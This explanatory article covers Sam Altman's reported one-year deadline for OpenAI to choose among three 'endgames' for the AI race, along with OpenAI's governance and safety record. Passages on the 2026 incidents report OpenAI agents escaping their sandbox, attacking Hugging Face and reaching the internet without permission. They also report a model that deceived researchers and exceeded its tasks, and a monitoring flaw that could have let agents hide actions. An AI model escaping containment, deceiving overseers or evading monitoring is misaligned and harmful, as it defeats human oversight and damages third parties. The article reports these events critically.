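# Sam Altman's one-year deadline for OpenAI to choose how the AI race should end

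## What did Altman tell OpenAI's staff in October 2026?

In mid-October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told his staff that the company must decide within a year how it wants the race to build ever more capable AI to end. He described three possible outcomes: an international agency could police the most advanced work, the leading companies could merge their efforts, or one firm could pull so far ahead that it shuts out all the others. Altman leaned towards the agency and rejected the last outcome.

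Altman's remarks became public through a leak on 19 October, when The Information published *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The report, by Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, cited two people with knowledge of a staff meeting the week before. It presented the three endgames as proposals the industry had already discussed for developing AI safely. Altman spoke just as the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". The term usually means AI far more capable than people in most fields, but since September 2026 the administration has also called all AI "Super Intelligence".

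Much of the detail in circulation comes from outlets that relayed the story, several of them Chinese. The fullest summary is *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by 龙 (Long Yue) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a longer piece from the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), mixes the report with its writer's own commentary. Another Chinese outlet, Xinzhiyuan (新智元), published *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). In English, The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes a few of Altman's words. All of these rely on the same report and the same two people, so their agreement on a point is not independent confirmation.

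### OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman co-founded the company in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit still governs it, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). It is one of a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The others most relevant here are Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. According to Xinzhiyuan, the group and OpenAI could not agree on how to build AI safely or how to govern it. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

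The race between OpenAI and Anthropic is close. In *AI #195*, published in mid-November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and three points behind on another. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading that week. Altman had told staff to expect OpenAI to list "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

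### The three paths

An international agency would inspect AI and hold it to common standards, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear facilities. Altman appeared to favour this path, according to the two people who described the meeting. Long notes that it would need the cooperation of every country that develops frontier models. In Huxiu's reading, labs could continue their research but would have to accept inspection and safety limits once a model reached a certain level of ability. The same article points out that the talk left open whether the agency could delay a release, or enter a lab to examine a model that nobody outside has seen.

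His preference was no surprise, since he had co-written a proposal for such an agency in May 2023. More recently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow frontier development "when needed". The News International's story may confuse readers on this point because its sentence about the path Altman favours comes straight after the description of the one he called terrible, though the rest of the sentence makes clear that he means global oversight.

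Altman called the lab merger the "Demis plan". About ten years ago, Demis Hassabis suggested an AI institution modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries set up together in 1954. Altman's version goes further. The main AI companies would either combine outright or do their research through one shared body, which would supply new models to the participating countries. The outlets relaying his remarks do not report that he chose between these two quite different options or gave a clear verdict on the merger itself. The News International comes closest, reporting that he sees it as an alternative that demands a lot of coordination and could prevent an arms race.

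The label is a poor guide to what Hassabis wants now. In July 2026, according to Huxiu, he proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Companies could at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements might come later. This would fall far short of a merger, which neither Google nor Anthropic has agreed to.

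In single-firm dominance, which Altman called the "Eliezer plan", one company is first to reach recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. That company would become rich enough to deny computing power to every other developer. In Altman's phrase, it would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips firms use to train and run their models. The plan is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who has warned for years that advanced AI threatens human survival. He described burning GPUs as a thought experiment and did not recommend it.

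"Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman told staff, according to The News International. He was going through the proposals in circulation and, according to Long, said he had included this one only for completeness. Xinzhiyuan gives another reason to keep it on the list. If the companies never agree to merge, the race will continue and could end this way. Every leading lab, including OpenAI, is already working towards recursive self-improvement. So although Altman described three paths, he asked OpenAI to choose between only two, and the one he rejected could happen without anyone at OpenAI choosing it.

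Yudkowsky has long-standing ties to some of Anthropic's core people, and Xinzhiyuan cites one person with knowledge of the matter who said that staff took the name "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic. Long writes that some employees understood it that way. On this reading, Altman was hinting that Anthropic is the company likely to end up controlling advanced AI alone. These accounts are evidence of how staff understood the remark, but weak evidence of what Altman meant. He has been willing to criticise Anthropic openly. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, he said he did not know whether its approach to developing AI was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

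### Coordination without giving ground

Altman told staff that the agency and the merger would both need large-scale coordination between companies or governments. He also said that OpenAI cannot currently give ground to its competitors.

How far these remarks conflict depends on the exact meaning of the second, which news outlets report differently. The News International says OpenAI cannot "afford to lose ground to competitors", while Huxiu says it cannot give up its advantage while it waits for everyone else to agree. Huxiu's wording is narrower and easier to reconcile with support for an agency, because it implies that OpenAI would accept limits that also bound its rivals but would not slow down alone in the meantime. But even on that reading, Anthropic and Google can reason the same way, which would leave each company waiting for the others to slow down first.

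A month before the talk, Altman had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can hold back a particular model it thinks is unsafe and still refuse to fall behind in general. But in October Altman allowed competitors' speed to influence OpenAI's, which his September statement seemed to rule out.

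Altman also complained that the industry has too few workable ways to put a "speed limit" on AI. Xinzhiyuan reports that he said this at the October meeting, after models from several labs had broken into computer systems, while Huxiu reports that he said it internally on an earlier occasion.

### What the deadline says

Long reports in one sentence that, according to Altman, OpenAI needs to decide within the coming year which path to push for. The body of Huxiu's article has nearly the same sentence, with OpenAI saying it "must" decide, but according to the summary at the top, Altman only hopes to settle the direction within a year. That asks less of staff than telling them OpenAI must decide. Neither outlet puts the deadline in quotation marks, and The News International leaves it out, so "within a year" is a paraphrase.

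The report appeared on Monday 19 October 2026 and placed the meeting in the previous week, which means 12 to 16 October if it fell on a working day. None of the accounts that relayed the report gives a calendar date for the decision, so the deadline of mid-October 2027 is inferred from the word "year". By early December 2026, about seven weeks after the meeting, OpenAI had announced no choice in these terms.

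It is less clear what OpenAI would be deciding. It could choose a policy to advocate, such as an agency or a merger, and argue for it in public and before governments. It could make a binding commitment, for example to open its labs to inspectors or to stop work at some measured level of capability. Or it could merge with its rivals itself.

The reports support the first of these. Both Long and Huxiu use the verb *tuidong*, to push for or promote, and Huxiu says what is at stake is how OpenAI will take part in making the rules. The circumstances also support this reading. OpenAI cannot create an international agency, which only governments can do, and it cannot merge with companies that have not agreed. A binding promise to hold back on its own would also be hard to reconcile with the remark about not giving ground. Huxiu adds that the talk was not a formal strategy document.

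Advocacy is weaker than the word "decide" might suggest, but it would still put some pressure on OpenAI to act. A company that publicly backs inspection will find it harder to object when inspectors ask for access. Advocating a merger of the main labs would add more pressure, because OpenAI could hardly campaign for one for long without saying whether it would join.

### Options outside the three paths

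Altman's list leaves out several arrangements that were already under way or came up soon afterwards. One is regulation by a single country, which the US administration was beginning to set up when he spoke. Another is industry self-regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Long, it would support independent evaluators working inside the labs and set rules for reporting safety incidents. The founders still disagree on whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

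Six weeks after the talk, Altman added an option to those he had given his staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that the labs agree among themselves on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement needs no international agency or merger, though it could lead to an agency or take the place of one.

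OpenAI could also back neither the agency nor the merger, by explicitly rejecting both or by letting October 2027 pass without a decision.

### Altman's public remarks

Ten days after the leak, Altman appeared on an interview show hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), was published on 29 October, and its title states his position. Its list of topics includes software vulnerabilities, mathematics and computing power, but not the three paths or a deadline. Altman criticised his own field for failing to explain why the potential harms of AI are worth risking, and he described the fear of people who expect to lose any control over their future.

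Altman's opposition to a single superintelligence fits the leaked account, in which he did not want one company to control advanced AI, but the two positions differ slightly. As Xinzhiyuan points out, a merged lab could also become the only place in the world that makes the strongest models. If Altman objects to there being only one superintelligence, whoever owns it, his objection also counts against the "Demis plan", and only the agency remains of the three paths. If he objects only to one company holding it, a merger controlled by many governments might still satisfy him.

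Altman leans towards the broader objection in another interview. According to a newsletter summary, The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, he rejects using fear of AI to justify giving control to a small group and asking everyone else to trust its judgment. The same worry would apply to a merged lab, since a few people would run it. Altman's public statements thus support the leak's claims that he prefers an agency and dislikes concentrated control, but the leak is the only source for the one-year deadline.

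## Why a year, and how firm is the deadline?

Nobody has published a reason for the one-year figure. Long's summary of the leaked meeting doesn't give one, and OpenAI hasn't explained it publicly. Any link between the deadline and the events described here is therefore inferred, mostly from timing. In the three months before Altman spoke, OpenAI's models had repeatedly got out of its control, and it had twice stopped training the most capable ones. OpenAI also expects AI to be doing much of its research by March 2028, not long after the deadline. But Altman may also have just used "a year" as a round figure to mean soon but not yet.

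### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. It has since admitted to dozens of other incidents. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). According to Long, the labs whose models broke into or damaged other companies' systems or their own also include Anthropic, Google and Meta.

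Altman called the July escape OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call in his September interview with Fortune. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires stricter security for models with that rating, during development as well as before release. OpenAI later confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, after several weeks of extra work on safeguards.

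By then Altman was talking about slowing down. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), he told a staff meeting in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he also expected a shift of focus to safety to require a sacrifice, but thought it worth making to keep up confidence in US AI companies.

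On 20 September another agent got out. It had no permission to use the internet, but found it could reach a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in under three months.

A few days later, news broke that OpenAI would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) retells a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. A Wallstreetcn headline from 30 September instead has Altman saying that OpenAI was holding the model back out of great caution, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation.

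Training resumed on 1 October, and Altman described the three paths to staff about two weeks later. Xinzhiyuan's account comes closest to linking the summer's incidents to the deadline, since it places his "speed limit" complaint at the same meeting. The incidents could explain why he wanted the question settled, but they don't explain the choice of a year as well. A company alarmed enough to stop training twice in three months might be expected to choose sooner than the following autumn.

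### Automated research by March 2028

OpenAI's research goals offer a better reason for a date in 2027. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a story from the technology site Engadget reprinted by Ammon News. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

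The target matters to the choice between the three paths because automated research is the first step towards recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress "within the next few years", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. A lab that believes this has good reason to want rules in place before it happens, because whoever gets there first might no longer need to agree to any.

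From the October 2026 meeting to March 2028 is 17 months. A decision in mid-October 2027 would use up 12 of them and leave about five. (OpenAI has named only the month, so the exact gap is between four and a half and five and a half months.)

Five months is enough time to announce a position and start campaigning for it, but very little time for governments to found an agency or for competing companies to combine. So if Altman counted back from March 2028, he left almost no time to carry out the choice. Perhaps he was thinking only about what OpenAI should argue for, which fits the wording of the leak, or perhaps he did not have March 2028 in mind.

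### OpenAI's record on its own dates

OpenAI has set itself dates and amounts before, and how it treated them is some guide to how it will treat October 2027.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", its name for keeping human control of AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and aimed to solve the main technical problems in that time. Those four years end in July 2027, three months before the deadline Altman gave his staff.

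The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. That month Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the pledge. OpenAI's researchers could request extra processors between quarterly budget meetings, but according to Fortune's sources, managers routinely refused the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Fortune's request for comment.

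Altman and Brockman did reply publicly to Leike, who had complained when he left that safety was taking second place to new products. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to artificial general intelligence and that they took their role very seriously, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. This is a reasonable enough defence of the company's general approach, but it does not explain the refused requests.

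The pledge was also hard to check because it was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year since, for example, the pledged amount would have been only 2.5% of it by July 2026. A small share today would therefore not prove that OpenAI broke its word. The refused requests and the end of the team are better evidence that it did.

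In early September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an AI research intern by that month. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The company was on time, and the progress looks real, but "intern-level" can mean many things, and OpenAI both supplied the definition and judged whether it had met it.

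OpenAI has changed its goal for March 2028 but kept the date. The Decoder describes the original aim as a fully autonomous system that could do research on its own. In a June 2026 post, Altman and Pachocki expected only that AI "may" do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, working with human researchers. They said that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The same post still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's core goals, so this was a partial retreat. Three months later, when it announced the intern, OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Ammon News, which sounds closer to the original goal than to the June version.

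OpenAI's 2018 charter included an older promise about how the race should end, though with no date. Under what insiders called the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In 2019, as OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei asked Altman to protect this clause above all else, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the draft deal let Microsoft block any merger. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes their investigation in *OpenAI #16*. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest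 rival, so he is hardly a neutral witness, though the account draws on notes he kept.

This is a small sample, and the promises differ a good deal, but OpenAI kept the promise to build something it wanted anyway. It fell short on the superalignment pledge, which took processors away from other work. Announcing a preferred path by October 2027 would require little sacrifice, and on this record OpenAI could well do it on time, perhaps in terms vague enough to fit more than one outcome. It is much less certain that OpenAI would then accept limits on its own work.

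### What the September pause cost

The best evidence that OpenAI will give up a competitive advantage for safety is its recent pause. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in its statement of 30 November that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Some of that cost is visible. After the agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing news site Qianlong (千龙网). Research had already been disrupted over the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial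 and reward, for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring was already using roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The superalignment figure is similar only by coincidence, because it measures something different.

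Other facts make the September pause look less damaging to OpenAI's competitive position. Training resumed 11 days after the escape, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. Qianlong notes that ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running. Anthropic was slowing down too. After escapes of its own, it suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. A company loses less ground by pausing when a main rival is also holding back. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was still level with Anthropic or close behind. From outside, the lost ground looks real but modest, though OpenAI has given no figure for it.

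OpenAI had said it would end the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training. Outsiders have had less chance to check the company's defences. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, BNN Bloomberg writes. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

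The pause counts against a cynical reading of the deadline. OpenAI stopped work without waiting for its rivals to agree, only weeks before Altman told staff that the company could not give ground to them. But an escaped agent forced the pause in September, and OpenAI could see what it had to fix before restarting. Nothing comparable will automatically force a decision in October 2027. Altman could let the deadline pass without stopping any training runs or explaining himself to anyone outside the company.

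### What binds OpenAI to October 2027

Very little holds OpenAI to the deadline. The company has made no public commitment to choose by then, and the only source for the deadline is a paraphrased leak. Altman can say that he was misunderstood or was only thinking aloud, and no published text would contradict him.

The accounts also attribute the choice only to "OpenAI", which could mean Altman himself, the board or the nonprofit above it. It is therefore unclear who would have failed to decide if October 2027 passed without an announcement. None of the accounts mentions a penalty for missing the date or defines what would count as a decision. According to Constantin, the proposal on capability limits that Altman and Brockman published in November also does not specify who would check that labs kept to the limits or what would happen to one that did not.

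Informal pressure could still push OpenAI to decide, though it doesn't tie the company to a particular month. Employees heard the deadline and can ask about it, and investors may ask too if OpenAI's delayed share listing goes ahead in 2027. Another serious escape could bring the decision forward, much as the July attack changed how Altman talked about slowing down.

The deadline is best understood as a statement of intent. Altman made it after a frightening summer and seems to have meant it. OpenAI could make the deadline much firmer with very little effort by publishing the date and saying who will decide, but it had done neither by early December 2026.

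## Who at OpenAI has the power to choose?

Different choices would need approval from different people at OpenAI. Altman could change the company's policy position with little more than his senior colleagues' agreement. Opening the labs to outside inspectors would probably need a safety committee's consent as well. A merger would need written approval from the nonprofit that controls the business.

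### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI has had two main parts since it restructured on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

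The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Yet the Foundation held only 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Any shares issued since then will have changed the split.

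The Foundation has money at stake too. Its OpenAI shares and its rights to receive more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If one of the three paths made OpenAI less valuable, the Foundation would have less to give away.

Nearly the same people oversee the Foundation and the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. Altman is on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The other two Foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, led OpenAI's research on AI alignment until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models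 for the US government.

Kolter and Christiano also sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation owes much of this control to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both reviewed the restructuring. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the two attorneys general pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

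The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fullest account of what OpenAI promised in return. Besides covering the Foundation's power over the board, it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The company must also sign a contract giving the safety committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on those issues.

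Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published that contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. People outside the company therefore don't know how much the committee can approve or refuse.

Neither attorney general can veto a merger, so one who objected would have to go to court. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the deal. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

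California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already sued both the Foundation and the company on another matter, the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in mid-November, he accuses them of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. The case rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. An injunction could impose safety controls on OpenAI whichever path the company prefers. But Bonta filed about four months after the attack, and a contested case can take years.

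Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, also went to court in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's founding purpose. The case reached a jury trial in the spring of 2026 but has not taken control away from the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation still held its Class N stock in September, four months after directors testified, and California's suit in November named the same two bodies.

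Kolter testified at the trial on 12 May that the Foundation's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said the company had not pushed back. Taylor told the court that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

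### Who would have to approve what

OpenAI needs the fewest approvals to adopt a new policy position. Its published undertakings don't require a vote before it backs an international agency or a merger, or drops its support for either. Altman has set out company policy under his own name before. In April 2026, he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, "international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This was already close to the path he favoured in October.

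The directors could still overrule or dismiss Altman. Any change to the mission would also require the Foundation's written approval, with notice to California. But OpenAI could back an agency without changing the mission, which is that artificial general intelligence should benefit humanity, whoever builds it.

It is harder to say who could agree to outside inspection, because the term covers very different arrangements. Managers can presumably arrange a limited review, such as the pilot by METR and Redwood Research, on their own authority. A standing right to enter the labs, examine unreleased models or stop a training run would be a much larger commitment. Management would negotiate it, and the company's board would probably have to approve it. The safety committee's approval right should also apply, since such an agreement would almost certainly count as a matter of "safety and security".

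The rule that directors may consider only the mission would then matter, because a director could not properly vote against inspection on the grounds that it would delay a profitable product. They could still argue that inspectors might leak the company's secrets, or that OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival and so fail in its mission. The argument about rivals weakens the rule, because directors could use it to defend OpenAI's commercial lead on safety grounds. Altman's remark about not giving ground to competitors could also be presented as a safety argument.

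Governments could of course make inspection compulsory by law, in which case OpenAI's consent would not matter.

A full merger would need the most approvals:

1. The company's board would negotiate the deal and agree to it.
2. The Foundation would give California its 21 days' notice of a change of control, and Delaware notice of the changes in governance.
3. The Foundation's board would approve the deal in writing before the company signed. The memorandum requires this for any sale of material assets and any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in company charters normally covers a merger in which the existing owners lose control.
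4. Shareholders would vote, as Delaware law normally requires. No shareholder had a majority in October 2025.

Microsoft has contractual rights of its own, and competition authorities would also examine the deal.

Setting up the shared research body in Altman's "Demis plan" might not require all of these steps. If OpenAI kept its owners and only licensed its technology to the new body, lawyers could argue that it hadn't changed ownership or sold material assets. OpenAI might then not need the Foundation's written approval, though the safety committee would still have a claim to be consulted. Nobody has published a plan detailed enough to settle this.

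Foundation board members who support a merger could also cite the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is still on the company's website. In 2025, the company committed to using the charter's principles in carrying out its mission.

### Altman and Brockman

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a great deal of power inside the company, although the formal rules leave him out and he isn't on the Foundation's board. He runs day-to-day operations while Altman remains chief executive, according to a Verge report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In August, Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Altman would need him to carry out any choice that changed how the labs work.

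Altman told The New York Times on 18 November that the two both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). But they differ over the risks and over what it would take to prevent a loss of control. Altman said they talk through these differences and work towards a shared position, and that OpenAI could succeed without either of them.

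This is only Altman's account, and in EconoTimes' summary he does not say whether he or Brockman is more worried, or how either ranks an agency against a merger. Despite their differences, they published a joint proposal on capability limits 12 days later. Altman may therefore need to bargain with Brockman before October 2027, but there is no evidence that Brockman would block an agency.

### What staff can do

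Employees have changed Brockman's mind at least once, in a dispute over OpenAI's public line on AI policy and politics. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, described the episode in Semafor using internal Slack messages. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given staff a preview of a blog post on the subject. A dispute over whether to promote an international agency or a merger would be of the same sort, about what the company says in public and whom it supports, although this one concerned neither.

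Individual employees have much less protection. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The three published a letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers said OpenAI removed them because it put its corporate interests before safety.

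The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. But OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, days before Altman described the three paths to staff. Even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals, some employees listening to him may have concluded that it was risky to press him on safety.

### Could Altman decide alone?

The best evidence that Altman could make the choice is what happened in November 2023. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to remove him and to look for another path for the company. It dismissed him and approached Anthropic about a merger, but could not make either decision last. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left the board.

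Some critics think the Foundation's control means no more today. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That goes a little too far. The 2023 dismissal was a failed attempt to impose those values, and Kolter's committee has since asked for delays without meeting resistance. But delaying a model is a much smaller matter than overruling the chief executive on how the AI race should end.

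The present board also looks poorly placed to challenge Altman. Nine of its 11 members would be reviewing a decision they had already discussed as directors of the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff to help it oversee the business, and the members of the safety committee are part-time. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties give some directors another reason not to oppose Altman, though they do not prove that any of them would vote with him.

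Altman can adopt a policy position almost alone. He needs no formal consent, though he would want Brockman's support and would have to avoid a staff revolt. He cannot decide on a merger alone, because the Foundation could stop it by withholding approval, and shareholders could also vote against it. Withholding approval would be easier for the Foundation's directors than dismissing a chief executive, because they would not have to find a successor or persuade anyone to stay. A decision on inspection would depend on the safety committee, which has the right to object but has not yet faced a choice this large.

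Investors have less influence over the other choices. They cannot replace the directors, so their main leverage is refusing to give OpenAI more money. Staff can threaten to quit, which was enough to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023. But nearly all of them wanted him back. They would have much less power if they disagreed about whether the race should end with an agency or a merger.

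## What would backing an international agency commit OpenAI to?

Announcing support for an international agency would not legally oblige OpenAI to do anything. Obligations would come later, if governments built the agency, and how strict they were would depend on which version OpenAI had backed. In 2023 its leaders proposed an authority that could inspect labs and restrict what they released. In September 2026, about three weeks before Altman described the three paths to staff, the company asked only for shared technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore.

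### From inspections to standards

The earliest version is the most demanding. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. It could also set the level of security they had to maintain. Tracking computing power and energy use might make all this workable, the three thought. Companies would start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then do the same. Developers below the threshold would need no licences or audits. (The same post also floated a government-backed project that existing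 labs would join, an early relative of the merger.)

Two and a half years later, OpenAI's recommendations no longer included the agency. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if superintelligence arrived too fast for ordinary regulation, the company would probably have to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, such as their AI safety institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks.

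Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said the world "may need something like the IAEA" and that such an agency should above all be able to respond rapidly when circumstances change. The demand for speed was new, but "may need" was, if anything, more hesitant than the 2023 wording. Yet he said in the same speech that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

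In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) used *Built for broad benefit* to call for an organisation that could help slow frontier development. They wanted it to "make it possible for the world to take coordinated action", which leaves open whether it could order a slowdown itself or would only help governments agree on one. They did not mention inspections or audits.

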